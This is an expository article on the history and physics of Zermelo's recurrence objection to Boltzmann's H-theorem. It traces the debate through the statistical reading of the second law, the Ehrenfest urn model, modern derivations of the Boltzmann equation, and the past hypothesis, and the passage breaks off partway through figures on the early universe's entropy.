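# Zermelo's recurrence objection to Boltzmann and the statistical arrow of time

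## Zermelo's objection and the two theorems behind it

The recurrence objection is the argument that the entropy of a closed system of particles obeying ordinary mechanics cannot rise for ever. Ernst Zermelo raised it in 1896, in *Ueber einen Satz der Dynamik und die mechanische Wärmetheorie* ("On a theorem of dynamics and the mechanical theory of heat"), against the kinetic theory of gases, which treats heat as the motion of molecules. The Austrian physicist Ludwig Boltzmann (1844–1906) had claimed to derive the second law of thermodynamics from that motion. Under the second law, the entropy of an isolated body never falls, which is why milk stirred into coffee does not separate out again. Zermelo cited the French mathematician Henri Poincaré's 1890 theorem that a bounded mechanical system, starting from almost any state, returns arbitrarily close to that state again and again. When the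 gas returns close to its starting state, its entropy returns close to its starting value, so the gas must lose any entropy it gained in between.

### A gas in a box

A gas of N molecules is sealed in a box with elastic, insulating walls. A complete description of the gas at one instant requires three position coordinates and three velocity components for each molecule, or 6N numbers in all. This list of numbers is called a microstate. Physicists treat it as the coordinates of a single point in a 6N-dimensional space, called phase space, so the whole history of the gas is a curve in that space.

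Nobody can observe a microstate. Instruments measure the temperature, the pressure, and roughly how the density varies from place to place. These large-scale facts make up the macrostate. A vast number of microstates share each macrostate, so a macrostate is a region of phase space with a volume. *Boltzmann's H-theorem, its limitations, and the birth of (fully) statistical mechanics* (Brown and Myrvold, 2018) gives the modern form of Boltzmann's entropy as a constant times the logarithm of that volume.

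The phase-space volumes of different macrostates differ enormously. If all the molecules are in the left half of the box, each has half the room, so the volume shrinks by a factor of 2 for every molecule. For 100 molecules, that is a factor of about 10³⁰, and a cubic centimetre of air holds about 10¹⁹ molecules. One macrostate, equilibrium, fills almost all the available phase space and has the highest entropy.

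### The H-theorem and its assumption

Boltzmann arrived at this idea of entropy only in 1877. In 1872 he measured the distance from equilibrium in another way. He described the gas by a function f(v), the share of molecules whose velocity lies near v, and formed the quantity

H = ∫ f(v) ln f(v) d³v.

H is large when the velocities are concentrated in a narrow range and small when they are spread out. For a given energy, it is smallest when f has the bell-shaped form that James Clerk Maxwell found for a gas in equilibrium. Up to constants, H is the negative of the entropy, so entropy rises when H falls.

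Boltzmann's gas consisted of hard spheres, spread evenly through the box with no preferred direction of motion, and so thin that three molecules never meet at once. Only collisions between pairs can then change the velocity distribution f. Boltzmann took the number of collisions that change two molecules' velocities from v₁ and v₂ to v₁′ and v₂′ to be proportional to f(v₁)f(v₂). This assumes that molecules about to collide have uncorrelated velocities, which is known as the collision assumption, the Stosszahlansatz or molecular chaos. Under the same assumption, the number of reverse collisions, from v₁′ and v₂′ to v₁ and v₂, is proportional to f(v₁′)f(v₂′).

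Write a for the second product and b for the first. When one adds up the effect of all collisions, the rate of change of H comes out as minus a sum of terms of the form (a − b)(ln a − ln b), each with a positive weight. The logarithm grows with its argument, so the two brackets always have the same sign and no term can be negative. Hence

dH/dt ≤ 0,

with equality only for Maxwell's distribution. This is the H-theorem.

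Boltzmann presented the H-theorem as a rigorous proof that a gas must approach equilibrium, whatever velocities it starts with. Uffink (2006), in *Compendium of the foundations of classical statistical physics*, points out that Boltzmann introduced the collision assumption as almost self-evident and of no special interest. Yet the proof depends on it at every moment. If the assumption holds at one moment, H does not rise at that moment, but for H never to rise, the assumption has to hold again after each collision, for as long as the gas exists. Brown and Myrvold note another limit, which is that Boltzmann's basic proof requires an evenly spread gas and so does not cover the textbook case of a gas released from one corner of its container.

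Josef Loschmidt, Boltzmann's former teacher and lifelong friend, raised the first serious objection in 1876. He imagined a vessel in which all the atoms but one lie at rest on the bottom. The moving atom strikes the others and stirs them up, until the gas settles into Maxwell's distribution. If every velocity is then reversed, the atoms retrace their paths, because the laws of mechanics work equally well backwards. After the same time again they lie on the bottom, with one atom carrying all the energy, and H has risen by as much as it fell before. Mechanics alone therefore cannot make H fall from every starting state. In 1894 the British mathematicians S. H. Burbury and G. H. Bryan traced the asymmetry to the collision assumption, which Boltzmann had applied to the velocities before a collision. If it is applied to the velocities after a collision instead, the same algebra yields dH/dt ≥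 0. Loschmidt's argument establishes that H rises from some microstates, but not that any real gas ever gets into one. As Brown and Myrvold observe, the collision assumption might happen to be true of real gases at all times. Zermelo also saw that Loschmidt had left open the possibility of a whole region of starting states from which entropy rises without end.

### The recurrence theorem

Poincaré's 1890 prize essay on the three-body problem, how three masses move under their mutual gravity, contains the theorem that closes this gap. He was interested in the stability of the solar system. The theorem requires two conditions.

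The first is that the available phase space has a finite volume. A gas in a box meets it, because the walls limit the positions and the fixed total energy limits the velocities. The second is that the motion preserves volume. Take any region of microstates and let each of them evolve for the same length of time. The region may stretch and fold into fine threads, but its volume stays what it was, as the volume of a drop of dye does in an incompressible fluid. This is Liouville's theorem, and it holds whenever the forces depend only on the positions of the particles. (Strictly, conservation of energy keeps the gas on a surface inside phase space, and the motion preserves a weighted area on that surface. The argument runs the same way.)

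For any region g of phase space, however small, and any waiting time τ, the theorem is that the microstates in g that never return to g at time τ or later have measure zero. This means that their total volume is zero, just as a line has no area.

1. Call the set of never-returning microstates B. Let B evolve and record where it has got to after τ, 2τ, 3τ and so on. Call these images B₁, B₂, B₃ and so on.
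2. No two images overlap. Suppose that some microstate belonged to both B₃ and B₅. Mechanics fixes the past of a microstate as well as its future, so run this one back by 3τ. Since it was in B₃, it is now in B, and therefore in g. Since it was in B₅, it is now also in B₂, so it is the place that some member of B has reached after 2τ. That member has come back to g, which no member of B ever does. The same reasoning excludes an overlap between any other pair, and between B and its own images.
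3. By Liouville's theorem every image has the same volume as B.
4. Infinitely many regions of equal volume, none overlapping another, fit into a finite space only if that volume is zero.

The same proof works for a waiting time of 2τ, 3τ or any larger multiple. For each multiple, it excludes only a set of volume zero, and all these sets together still have volume zero. So almost every microstate in g returns to g infinitely often, and since g can be arbitrarily small, the returns can be as close to the starting microstate as one likes.

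Zermelo gave a different proof and illustrated the three-dimensional case with an incompressible fluid flowing steadily in a closed vessel. If the flow is divided into thin tubes, the fluid cannot break through the side of a tube or pile up inside it, so every tube must run back into itself. Single streamlines may fail to return, since one that heads straight for a solid obstacle can creep towards it for ever, but such lines never fill a tube of any thickness. Boltzmann accepted the theorem, but in *Über einen mechanischen Satz Poincaré’s* he complained that Zermelo had not worked out the proof far enough to make clear what it depended on.

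### No function can rise for ever

The objection follows in one step. Let S be any continuous function of the microstate, such as the entropy. Suppose that from some starting point S climbs from below a value R to above it. Because S is continuous, it makes the same climb from every microstate in a small enough region g around that point. Almost all of these microstates later return to g, where S is below R, so S must fall again for them. Therefore no such function can rise forever from all the starting states of a region, however small the region is. This rules out the possibility that Loschmidt had left open.

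The argument is strong because it assumes so little. It holds for any number of molecules, whatever the details of their collisions. Zermelo even considered that temperature and entropy might depend on a short stretch of the motion rather than a single instant. The argument still holds, because the first microstate of the stretch determines the rest, so the stretch recurs when that microstate does. The conclusion follows even more directly for the entropy of 1877, which is not continuous because it jumps as the gas passes from one macrostate to the next. Almost every microstate in the initial macrostate returns to that macrostate, and the entropy then has exactly its initial value.

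H does not rise as long as the collision assumption holds, and Zermelo's objection reveals no mistake in Boltzmann's algebra. But the recurrence theorem rules out the assumption holding at all times in a finite gas, except perhaps for starting states of total volume zero. It also follows, as Zermelo himself concluded, that Maxwell's distribution cannot be a permanent final state. Uffink considers the argument entirely correct, and it is hard to see how one could defend the H-theorem as Boltzmann stated it in 1872.

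Zermelo had a second argument, which uses the preservation of volume but not recurrence. For any region g, he defined its "future" G as the region containing every microstate that any member of g will ever reach. If S rises along every path that starts in g, it also rises along every path that starts in G, because each of those is the later part of a path from g. The integral of S over G must then grow as G evolves. But the evolved region lies inside G, because any state reached from G is also reached from g, and it has the same volume as G. The two regions can differ only by a set of volume zero, so the integral cannot have changed, which contradicts the assumption that S rises along every path from g.

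Poincaré had published a related proof in 1889, before he had the recurrence theorem. He aimed it at Hermann von Helmholtz's attempt to explain irreversible processes by mechanical systems with hidden motions, and concluded that the growth of entropy could not be reconciled with the principle of least action, from which mechanics follows. Both proofs require entropy to have a value when the gas is out of equilibrium. Brown and Myrvold regard recurrence as the stronger result because it rules out strictly irreversible behaviour whether or not such an entropy exists.

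### The ways out

A theorem with conditions invites the reply that nature does not meet them, and Zermelo went through the possibilities.

Phase space could have infinite volume if molecules scattered to infinity or reached unlimited speeds. A rigid container prevents the scattering. Unlimited speeds would require unlimited work, which could come only from two attracting particles approaching each other without limit. Zermelo held that experience obliges us to assume that particles repel each other at very short distances. This is a good answer for a gas in a vessel, but it does not carry over to the universe, and some modern cosmological theories use an unbounded phase space.

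Recurrence might also be avoided if the forces depended on velocities as well as positions, because Liouville's theorem could then fail. To conserve energy, the additional forces would have to do no work, so their direction would have to depend on how the particles are moving. Zermelo objected that such forces could no longer act separately between each pair of particles by the rule of action and reaction, which he took to be essential to atomic theory. This objection is less convincing today than his others because it rests on a nineteenth-century picture of what atoms must be like. But velocity-dependent forces also offer less of an escape from recurrence than he allowed. The force on a charged particle in a fixed magnetic field depends on velocity and does no work, yet the motion still preserves phase-space volume, so recurrence still holds.

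The remaining possibility is that nature realises only starting states from the set of volume zero that the theorem exempts. Zermelo conceded that nobody could refute this, but he rejected it on two grounds. First, in mechanics every conceivable starting state is physically possible, at least within certain limits, and it would be strange if the overwhelming majority never occurred. Second, the slightest displacement of one molecule can turn an exceptional state into a recurring one, whereas the laws of nature apply to ranges and approximations, never to perfectly exact values. He wrote that such an assumption would stand alone in physics and that he did not believe it would satisfy anyone for long. Brown and Myrvold find these reasons far from conclusive, and logically they are right, because a preference about what makes a good explanation is not a proof. Still, anyone defending the strict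 second law this way would have to suppose that every isolated gas ever prepared had started with infinite precision in one of the exempt states, and no known physical mechanism could arrange that.

Either the second law or the mechanical theory of heat therefore needs a fundamentally different formulation. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Boltzmann's Work in Statistical Physics* (2004), Uffink describes Zermelo's paper as neutral between the two. Its argument is neutral, but its wording leans slightly against the mechanical theory. Zermelo offered the choice to those who still could not bring themselves to give up the mechanical view at last, and he would hardly have put it that way if he had no preference. He was then an assistant in Berlin to Max Planck, who did not favour mechanical explanations of heat either.

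### Poincaré's appeal to experience

Poincaré had already applied his theorem to the kinetic theory in *Le mécanisme et l'expérience*, a short article of 1893 for a philosophy journal, though Zermelo believed that Poincaré had not noticed what the theorem meant for molecules. Poincaré argued that, on the kinetic theory, the world drifts towards a state in which nothing seems to change. He compared this state to a slumber from which the world wakes after millions of millions of centuries. Maxwell had imagined a demon, a tiny being who makes heat flow from cold to hot by sorting molecules one at a time. Poincaré remarked that "it will suffice to have a little patience" to see heat flow that way, without the demon's skill.

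Poincaré used the same mathematics as Zermelo, but he objected that the theory might conflict with experience. In his closing sentence, which Brown and Myrvold quote, he condemns mechanism only if the experimental laws really turn out to differ from the theoretical ones. His objection therefore fails if the gas takes far longer to return than anyone could watch, because no observation would then contradict the theory. Uffink judges Poincaré too hasty for this reason. Zermelo's first paper instead shows that two statements, that entropy never falls and that a gas is a finite mechanical system, cannot both be exactly true. This holds however long the gas takes to return, so we can keep both statements only by treating one as inexact, as Boltzmann did when he answered that the second law is only statistical.

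### When volume zero means improbable

Zermelo described the recurring states as the more probable ones, "mathematically considered". The qualification is needed because the recurrence theorem is about volumes, not about what is likely to happen. A gas's whole path through phase space, from the infinite past to the infinite future, is a curve, and for a system of many particles a curve has volume zero. The gas is therefore always in a set of volume zero, so a set's lack of volume is no reason to expect the gas to be outside it.

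The non-returning states have volume zero. To conclude that the gas will almost certainly return, one must also assume that the volume of a set of microstates measures the probability of finding the gas in it. Poincaré stated this assumption explicitly in 1890, when he defined probability by volume. In his 1893 article he left it out and wrote as if a bounded world always returned. Brown and Myrvold argue that Zermelo's objection depends on the same assumption wherever it claims to go further than Loschmidt's. Without it, Zermelo and Loschmidt have shown only that troublesome microstates exist, not that real gases are typically in one.

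Mechanics does not supply this link between volume and probability, although Liouville's theorem makes volume a natural choice, since a probability defined by volume does not change merely because time passes. Boltzmann could not consistently object to the link, because he had been measuring the probability of a macrostate by its volume since 1877, and by that measure the states that never return have probability zero.

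## Boltzmann's reply that the second law is statistical

Boltzmann answered in the same volume of the *Annalen der Physik* with his *Reply to Zermelo's Remarks on the Theory of Heat* (1896), in which he accepted Poincaré's theorem but denied that it harmed his theory. On his account, the second law is a statement of probability. A gas far from equilibrium will almost certainly approach equilibrium and stay close to it for an enormously long time, but it will eventually return to its starting state, as the theorem requires. Boltzmann complained that he had said all this before, and added that Zermelo's misreading at least showed that somebody in Germany had noticed his work. Uffink finds this complaint of neglect hard to take seriously, because Berlin had offered Boltzmann a prestigious chair eight years earlier.

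### The H-curve and the dice

Boltzmann based his argument on what he called the H-curve, the graph of H against time for a single gas. If the gas has infinitely many molecules, the curve almost always falls towards its minimum and stays there, and the recurrence theorem does not apply. If the number is large but finite and the gas is followed for ever, the curve is still very close to its minimum nearly all the time, but it occasionally rises to a peak. High peaks are far rarer than low ones. If H starts at a high peak, it will almost certainly fall and spend an immense time near its minimum before it rises as high again.

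Boltzmann thought Zermelo was claiming that only exceptional starting states lead to Maxwell's distribution. He replied that the exceptional states are the ones that never lead to it, such as one in which every molecule moves back and forth at right angles to the same two walls. As Uffink observes, the two men were talking past each other. Zermelo meant an approach to equilibrium that continues for ever, while Boltzmann meant one that lasts a very long time. The H-curve of a finite gas never settles to a limit, so Boltzmann had conceded the point in Zermelo's sense.

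The gas stays near equilibrium for so long because nearly all microstates have velocities that closely fit Maxwell's distribution. Boltzmann compared this with 6,000 throws of a die. Any particular sequence with 1,000 of each number is as probable as 6,000 ones in a row, but about 10⁴⁶⁶⁰ sequences contain 1,000 of each number and only one consists entirely of ones. He likened Zermelo to a dice player who calculates that a run of 1,000 ones is possible and decides that the dice are loaded because he has never seen such a run.

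The joke is a good answer to Poincaré's appeal to experience, but it doesn't answer Zermelo's first paper, which made no such appeal. Boltzmann also wrongly described that paper as a call to give up the mechanical theory. Zermelo had offered an alternative, which Boltzmann in effect accepted by calling the second law statistical.

Boltzmann named cases where exceptions to the second law might appear. He expected the law to fail for bodies of only a few molecules, and he noted that small particles suspended in a gas already moved as they would if molecules struck them unevenly. In 1897 he again mentioned such particles as a source of new observations, and Einstein's work on this Brownian motion supported him in 1905. The statistical reading therefore had consequences that the strict second law did not, and some of them could be observed with a microscope.

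### How long a gas takes to return

In an appendix, Boltzmann estimated the recurrence time for one cubic centimetre of air. He put neighbouring molecules 10⁻⁶ cm apart, which gives a million along each edge and n = 10¹⁸ molecules. He wrote "Trillion", which means 10¹⁸ in German. Each molecule starts at 500 metres per second and collides 4 × 10⁹ times a second. Since every collision involves two molecules, the gas has 2 × 10²⁷ collisions a second. Uffink's text gives Boltzmann's number of molecules as 10⁹, which fits neither the spacing nor the collision rate.

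In his estimate, Boltzmann required only an approximate return. He counted a molecule as back if each component of its velocity was within 1 metre per second of its original value and its centre was in the same cube of edge 10⁻⁷ cm.

1. If one molecule had all the energy, its speed would be 500√n, or 5 × 10¹¹ metres per second. The possible velocities of all the molecules together therefore fill a ball of that radius in about 3n dimensions. Boltzmann left the number of unit cubes in this ball as a formula, which comes to roughly 10^(9 × 10¹⁸).
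2. Each combination of velocities lasts until the next collision, so he divided by 2 × 10²⁷ to get a time in seconds. This takes only 27 off an exponent of 9 × 10¹⁸.
3. The positions must return as well, and Boltzmann said only that they contribute another factor of similar magnitude. Each molecule has 10²¹ small cubes to choose from, so the factor is 10^(21 × 10¹⁸).

The total is about 10^(3 × 10¹⁹) seconds. To show how large this number is, Boltzmann imagined that every star visible in the best telescope had planets as populous as the Earth, and that every inhabitant lived for a trillion years. The total number of seconds in all those lives would have fewer than 50 digits. By contrast, a gas whose molecules all started with the same speed would be close to Maxwell's distribution after a hundred-millionth of a second.

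In his second paper, *On the Mechanical Explanation of Irreversible Processes*, Zermelo objected that the estimate assumes the gas passes through every other arrangement before it repeats one. He was right that this assumption needs an argument. Suppose the molecules in Boltzmann's own example, which bounce between two walls, all move at 500 metres per second along separate lines and never meet. In a box one centimetre wide, they all return exactly to their starting state after 40 millionths of a second.

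A result Mark Kac proved in 1947 shows how much one has to assume to calculate the average return time. Suppose a region A takes up a fraction p of the available phase space, and we follow the gas in equal time steps. We can sort the microstates in A by the number of steps they take to return. Those that take k steps occupy k separate regions of equal volume in turn before returning to A. All these regions together must fit into the available phase space, so the return time, averaged over A, is at most 1/p steps. It equals 1/p if the paths that start in A cover all of the available phase space, apart from a set of measure zero.

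Kac's lemma improves on Boltzmann's assumption because it does not require the gas to pass through every other state before it returns. But without some assumption about how much of phase space the paths cover, 1/p is only an upper limit, and Zermelo's complaint stands. Baldovin, Caprini and Vulpiani (2019), in *Irreversibility and typicality*, cite the lemma to explain why recurrence is no serious problem for large bodies. They are right for any gas whose path covers most of its phase space. Requiring the molecules to return only to the left half of the box, rather than to their original places, makes little practical difference. For 10¹⁸ molecules, that macrostate occupies 1 part in 2^(10¹⁸) of the phase-space volume, so the wait is about 10^(3 × 10¹⁷) steps.

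### An urn with a hundred balls

In 1907, Paul and Tatiana Ehrenfest devised a model in which one can calculate all of this exactly. Two urns hold 100 numbered balls between them. At each step, someone draws a number at random and moves the ball with that number to the other urn. If the left urn holds n balls, its count falls by one with probability n/100 and otherwise rises by one.

In the long run, every arrangement of the numbered balls occurs equally often. Of the 2¹⁰⁰ arrangements, the number with n balls on the left is the binomial coefficient C(100, n), so the mean return time to a count of n is 2¹⁰⁰/C(100, n) steps.

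| Balls in the left urn | Mean return time in steps | At one step a second |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12.6 | 13 seconds |
| 60 | 92 | a minute and a half |
| 70 | 43,000 | 12 hours |
| 80 | 2.4 × 10⁹ | 75 years |
| 90 | 7.3 × 10¹⁶ | 2.3 billion years |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 4 × 10²² years |

The distance of the count from 50 corresponds to H, and its higher peaks are rarer, as Boltzmann said. All the balls return to the left urn infinitely often, but even with only 100 balls, nobody would see it happen.

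A single run also behaves much like the average of many runs. On average, the excess over an even split shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2/N at each step, where N is the number of balls, so with 100 balls an excess of 30 falls to about 4 after 100 steps. Baldovin and colleagues simulated runs with a thousand and with a million balls, starting with 90% of them on one side. The runs stayed within three standard deviations of the average at almost all times. They also proved that the probability that a run stays close to the average for a number of steps proportional to N approaches 1 as N grows. This proves Boltzmann's claim about the second law for a model in which the meaning of "probably" is clear.

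Random draws produce the urn's long-run frequencies, but a gas evolves by mechanics alone. Zermelo noted that Boltzmann treated the volume of a macrostate as the share of time the gas spends there, and wrote, "I cannot find that he has actually proved this property." Boltzmann answered in 1897 that the most probable states also occur most often, except for a vanishingly small number of starting states, but he gave no proof.

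### Peaks and the direction of time

Zermelo objected that, to explain why we see H fall, Boltzmann must suppose that our observation starts at a maximum of the H-curve or just past one. But an observation can start at any moment, Zermelo argued, so every point of the curve would have to be a maximum, which is absurd for a curve that is not constant.

The urn shows where this goes wrong. Suppose that the left urn holds 80 balls. The next step takes the count to 79 with probability 0.8 and to 81 with probability 0.2. The same odds hold for the previous step, because over a long run the count passes from 79 to 80 exactly as often as from 80 to 79. The steps before and after are independent once the present count is fixed. Multiplying the odds gives:

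- a local peak (79, 80, 79), with probability 0.64;
- a rising flank (79, 80, 81), with probability 0.16;
- a falling flank (81, 80, 79), with probability 0.16;
- a local dip (81, 80, 81), with probability 0.04.

Most visits to 80 are peaks because higher excursions are much rarer. The share of peaks rises to 0.81 at 90 and is only 0.36 at 60. Boltzmann made the same claim about the H-curve in his second reply, in 1897. He said that unusually high points are mostly maxima, increasingly so the higher they are, while the low points that make up nearly all of the curve usually are not. Boltzmann was right that Zermelo had turned a statement about high points into one about all points.

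But the two flanks have equal probabilities, which supports another of Zermelo's objections, that probability theory by itself doesn't distinguish between the two directions of time. If the count is at 80 balls, it will probably move towards 50, and it probably just came from nearer 50 too. The same reasoning correctly predicts that a half-melted ice cube in a glass of water will melt further, but it also implies, absurdly, that the ice formed by chance out of lukewarm water.

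Boltzmann accepted the symmetry. In a paper dated Christmas 1897, which Shim (2025) translated in *A commented translation of Boltzmann's work, "Ueber die sogenannte H-Curve"*, he constructed an H-curve from repeated draws of black and white balls. He remarked that reversing the order of the draws would not change any general property of the curve. The observed direction must therefore have another source, which Boltzmann looked for in the starting state of the world.

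### From a conjecture to a theorem

Obtaining Boltzmann's result for a gas requires deriving it from the collisions themselves. In 1975 the mathematical physicist Oscar Lanford did this for a gas of hard spheres by deriving the Boltzmann equation. This 1872 equation describes how the distribution of molecules changes, and the H-theorem follows from it.

*Derivation of the Boltzmann equation from hard-sphere dynamics* (Bodineau, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) explains Lanford's proof that hard spheres follow the Boltzmann equation with a probability that approaches 1 in a certain limit. In this limit, the number of spheres N goes to infinity while their diameter ε shrinks so that Nε² stays fixed. Each sphere keeps colliding at about the same rate, although the spheres fill a vanishing share of the space. The proof assumes that the spheres start with almost independent positions and velocities.

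Lanford's derivation is an advance on Boltzmann's of 1872, which needed the collision assumption at every moment. Lanford assumed independence only at the start and derived it for later times. He traced a sphere's history back through all the collisions that could have affected it. Two spheres about to meet are correlated only if their histories overlap, and the probability of an overlap vanishes in the limit. But the sum over possible histories converges only for a small fraction of the mean free time, the average time between a molecule's collisions, which is about 10⁻⁹ seconds in ordinary air.

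Lanford's time limit remained for half a century, except in special cases, until Deng, Hani and Ma (2024) removed it in *Long time derivation of the Boltzmann equation from hard sphere dynamics*. Their proof covers any length of time over which the Boltzmann equation has a well-behaved solution, provided that the spheres are small and numerous enough. They tracked the whole collision history of the relevant spheres and proved that the remaining correlations stay small.

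None of this conflicts with the recurrence theorem, because the spheres move in unbounded space and so fail one of its conditions. The order of the limits also matters. The proof by Deng and colleagues belongs to the first of Boltzmann's two cases, in which the number of molecules becomes infinite before the time does. For a solution that lasts for ever, the time that the proof covers can grow with the number of spheres, but only as log|log ε|, which is about 3 when ε is 10⁻¹⁰. Deng and colleagues expect this rate can be improved. Recurrence times, however, grow exponentially with the number of molecules.

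The theorem also does not supply a direction of time. If the positions and velocities are independent at the start, reversing every velocity leaves them independent, so the theorem applies to the reversed gas too. H therefore falls in both directions of time from the starting moment, as it most probably does from 80 balls in the urn. In a passage quoted in *In Praise of Clausius Entropy* (2020), Lanford wrote that his result makes irreversible behaviour plausible but does not imply that it must occur.

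### A measured return

Quantum mechanics also has a recurrence theorem, and physicists have seen recurrences in systems of a few atoms. Rauer, Erne and colleagues (2017), in *Recurrences in an isolated quantum many-body system*, observed them in a system of thousands. They held two thin parallel clouds of ultracold rubidium, each with 2,300 to 4,800 atoms, in a box 38 to 60 micrometres long. Each cloud was a superfluid, whose atoms share a wave with a phase at every point. As long as atoms could tunnel between the clouds, the two phases stayed locked together. Rauer and colleagues then stopped the tunnelling and let each cloud evolve alone. After various delays they released the clouds, let them overlap, and read the phase difference along their length from the interference pattern.

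They measured how strongly the phase differences at two separate points agreed. The agreement decayed until the clouds were indistinguishable from a system in thermal equilibrium, then partly returned at times L/c and 2L/c, where L is the length of the box and c is the speed of sound. In a longer box, the returns came proportionally later. The returns were weaker at higher temperatures, and a third was usually too faint to detect.

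The experiment was designed to make the recurrence time short. The relevant motion consists of a few sound waves. In a box with hard walls, their frequencies are whole-number multiples of the lowest, so the waves soon fall back into step. In a trap without hard walls, the frequencies are not such multiples, and the disordered state lasts for a long time.

Only the measured quantity had to return, not the original state of the thousands of atoms. Another quantity, the average phase difference, did not return at all. The experiment therefore does not contradict Boltzmann's estimate for ordinary air. It does support Zermelo's remark that one cannot calculate a recurrence time from the number of particles alone, since it also depends on how they move.

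### The verdicts

The physicist Joel Lebowitz called Boltzmann's replies to Zermelo "superbly clear and right on the money". Goldstein agrees in *Boltzmann's Approach to Statistical Mechanics*. For 10²⁰ particles, the states out of equilibrium occupy only about one part in 10^(10²⁰) of the available phase space. He argues that the motion would have to be "ridiculously special" to keep a typical microstate from soon reaching equilibrium and staying there for an extremely long time. He says Loschmidt and Zermelo showed only that badly behaved microstates exist. This understates Zermelo's result, which covers almost every microstate. Boltzmann's position survives because the returns take so long.

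Uffink quotes Lebowitz's praise but rejects it. In his *Introductory note to 1896a, 1896b, and Boltzmann 1896, 1897* (2013), he concludes that "Zermelo has the better arguments in this debate". Boltzmann did not fully answer Zermelo's precise questions. He had also given readers reason to take the H-theorem literally. The first volume of his *Lectures on Gas Theory*, published in the same year as his reply, still presents the fall of H as necessary whenever the collision assumption holds.

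Both sides agree that recurrences happen and that nobody will see one in a jar of air. They disagree about whether the enormous phase-space volume of equilibrium is enough to explain why a gas reaches it. Goldstein holds that it is, for any motion that is not absurdly contrived. Uffink replies that a state's future depends on where it starts and on the forces, so it does not turn into another kind of state merely because there are more of that kind. The microstates that a gas never visits make up practically all of phase space, yet their number does not make the gas evolve towards them. Molecules that never collide keep their speeds forever, so they never reach Maxwell's distribution, however much volume it occupies. Frigg (2008), in *A Field Guide to Recent Work on the Foundations of Statistical Mechanics*, likewise calls the statistical second law a conjecture that still needs an argument.

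Uffink and Frigg have the stronger logical case, because comparing phase-space volumes does not account for how the gas moves. But Goldstein is right that the gas need not pass through all of phase space before settling, since that would take about as long as a recurrence and a real gas settles in a fraction of a second. For a thin gas of hard spheres, Lanford and then Deng and colleagues have supplied the missing argument, which required following the collisions in detail and confirms what Boltzmann expected.

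## Low entropy at the beginning, and universes with no equilibrium

Boltzmann's statistical argument works equally well in both directions of time, so it wrongly implies that a half-melted ice cube formed out of lukewarm water. Goldstein, Tumulka and Zanghì (2016), in *Is the Hypothesis About a Low Entropy Initial State of the Universe*, state that most microstates in a macrostate of less than maximal entropy evolve to higher entropy in both directions of time. Reversing every velocity swaps a microstate's past and future but normally leaves its macrostate unchanged. So if entropy will be higher an hour from now for nearly all the microstates, it was also higher an hour ago for nearly all of them.

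An old wedding photograph would then have formed by chance out of a grey smear, even though no wedding had taken place. Memories, fossils and laboratory notebooks would be just as misleading.

### Zermelo's charge and Boltzmann's assumption A

Zermelo objected that every observation would have to start at or just past a peak of the H-curve. He also argued that unless such starting states had a physical origin, Boltzmann was assuming what he had set out to prove.

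In his first reply, Boltzmann wrote that no one can say why the bodies around us are now in a very improbable state, any more than scientists can say why there are phenomena at all or why they follow laws. In 1897 he instead postulated that the universe, or at least a very large part of it around us, started from a very improbable state and is still in one. He called this assumption A, said it was unprovable, and added that one can never expect an explanatory principle to be explained itself.

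Boltzmann connected assumption A, which concerns the whole world, to the second law, which concerns gases in jars, by imagining a small system suddenly isolated from the rest of the universe. Because its surroundings are far from equilibrium, the system probably starts far from equilibrium too, and it then moves towards more probable states. His example was a vessel in which two gases have just begun to mix. If we seal off a small part at that moment, the mixing there continues in the same direction as in the rest of the vessel. Without assumption A, we would expect a newly isolated system to be in equilibrium already, and the rare exceptions would favour neither direction of time.

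This goes a long way towards meeting Zermelo's charge. Boltzmann no longer needed a separate assumption for each experiment, and a single assumption about the world explains why coffee cools in the same direction of time in every kitchen. But he still assumed the asymmetry rather than deriving it. Low total entropy is also not enough to explain what happens in the jar because, as Frigg points out, entropy can fall in one place while it rises by more elsewhere. We must also assume that the world's microstate is typical of its macrostate, so that the molecules of a newly isolated system are not arranged in a way that would make them unmix. This assumption is reasonable, but nobody has derived it for systems in general.

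### The past hypothesis

The philosopher David Albert gave assumption A its modern form, and the name "past hypothesis", in his book *Time and Chance* (2000). His theory has three parts: the time-symmetric laws of motion, a first macrostate of very low entropy, and a uniform probability measure over the microstates in that macrostate. The asymmetry comes entirely from applying the measure to the first macrostate instead of the present one.

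1. Call the first macrostate M₀ and spread the probability evenly over its phase-space volume.
2. Let all these microstates evolve to the present. By Liouville's theorem they still occupy the same tiny volume, now drawn out into threads that run through many macrostates.
3. Keep only those that lie in today's macrostate M. They fill at most a fraction e^(−(S − S₀)/k) of it, where S and S₀ are the entropies of M and M₀ and k is Boltzmann's constant. This step throws out almost all of M, including the microstates that made a higher-entropy past look certain.
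4. Compare the histories of the microstates that remain. In some, a camera at a wedding produced the photograph while total entropy rose. In others, the paper and dyes assembled themselves out of decayed matter. The chance assembly needs a huge fall in entropy, so it takes up a far smaller share of M₀, and the photograph is good evidence of a wedding.

The Ehrenfests' urn model with 100 balls illustrates the effect. If we know only that the left urn now holds 80 balls, the chance that it held 81 one step ago is 0.2. If we also learn that it held all 100 balls 26 steps ago, that chance rises to 0.79, while the odds for the next step stay the same.

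In the urn, the next step depends only on the present count. Under mechanics, we need a further assumption about the dynamics: the threads must be spread through M so finely that their futures look like those of M as a whole. Otherwise, the conditioning changes the predictions. The theory also has to place us before the universe first reaches equilibrium. Lazarovici and Reichert (2018), in *Arrow(s) of Time without a Past Hypothesis*, argue that this statement about our position in time is indispensable, and that it would be surprising to find it among the fundamental laws.

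Albert and the philosopher Barry Loewer nevertheless count the past hypothesis as a law. On their view, the laws are the statements that best combine simplicity with information about the world's history, and a short description of the first macrostate adds a great deal of information with little added complexity. Albert leaves that description to cosmologists.

### How special the beginning was

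Some 380,000 years after the Big Bang, matter filled space almost evenly, and the radiation left over from that time varies in temperature by only about one part in 100,000. In a box of ordinary gas, such an even spread would be equilibrium. But when gravity draws particles together, they speed up, and the larger range of possible velocities can add more phase-space volume than the smaller range of positions takes away. An evenly spread universe therefore has low entropy compared with a clumped one, and black holes are the extreme case of clumping.

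The physicist Roger Penrose used black holes to estimate how low the universe's entropy was at the beginning. According to *Foundations of Quantum Gravity* (2013), he took the universe's entropy today as an upper limit on its initial entropy, took the entropy of a black hole with the mass of the observable universe as the maximum, and converted the difference into a ratio of volumes. Carroll and Chen's *Spontaneous Inflation and the Origin of the Arrow of Time* (2004) gives figures that illustrate the calculation, with entropy in units of k.

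- The ordinary matter and radiation in the observable universe have an entropy of about 10⁸⁸.
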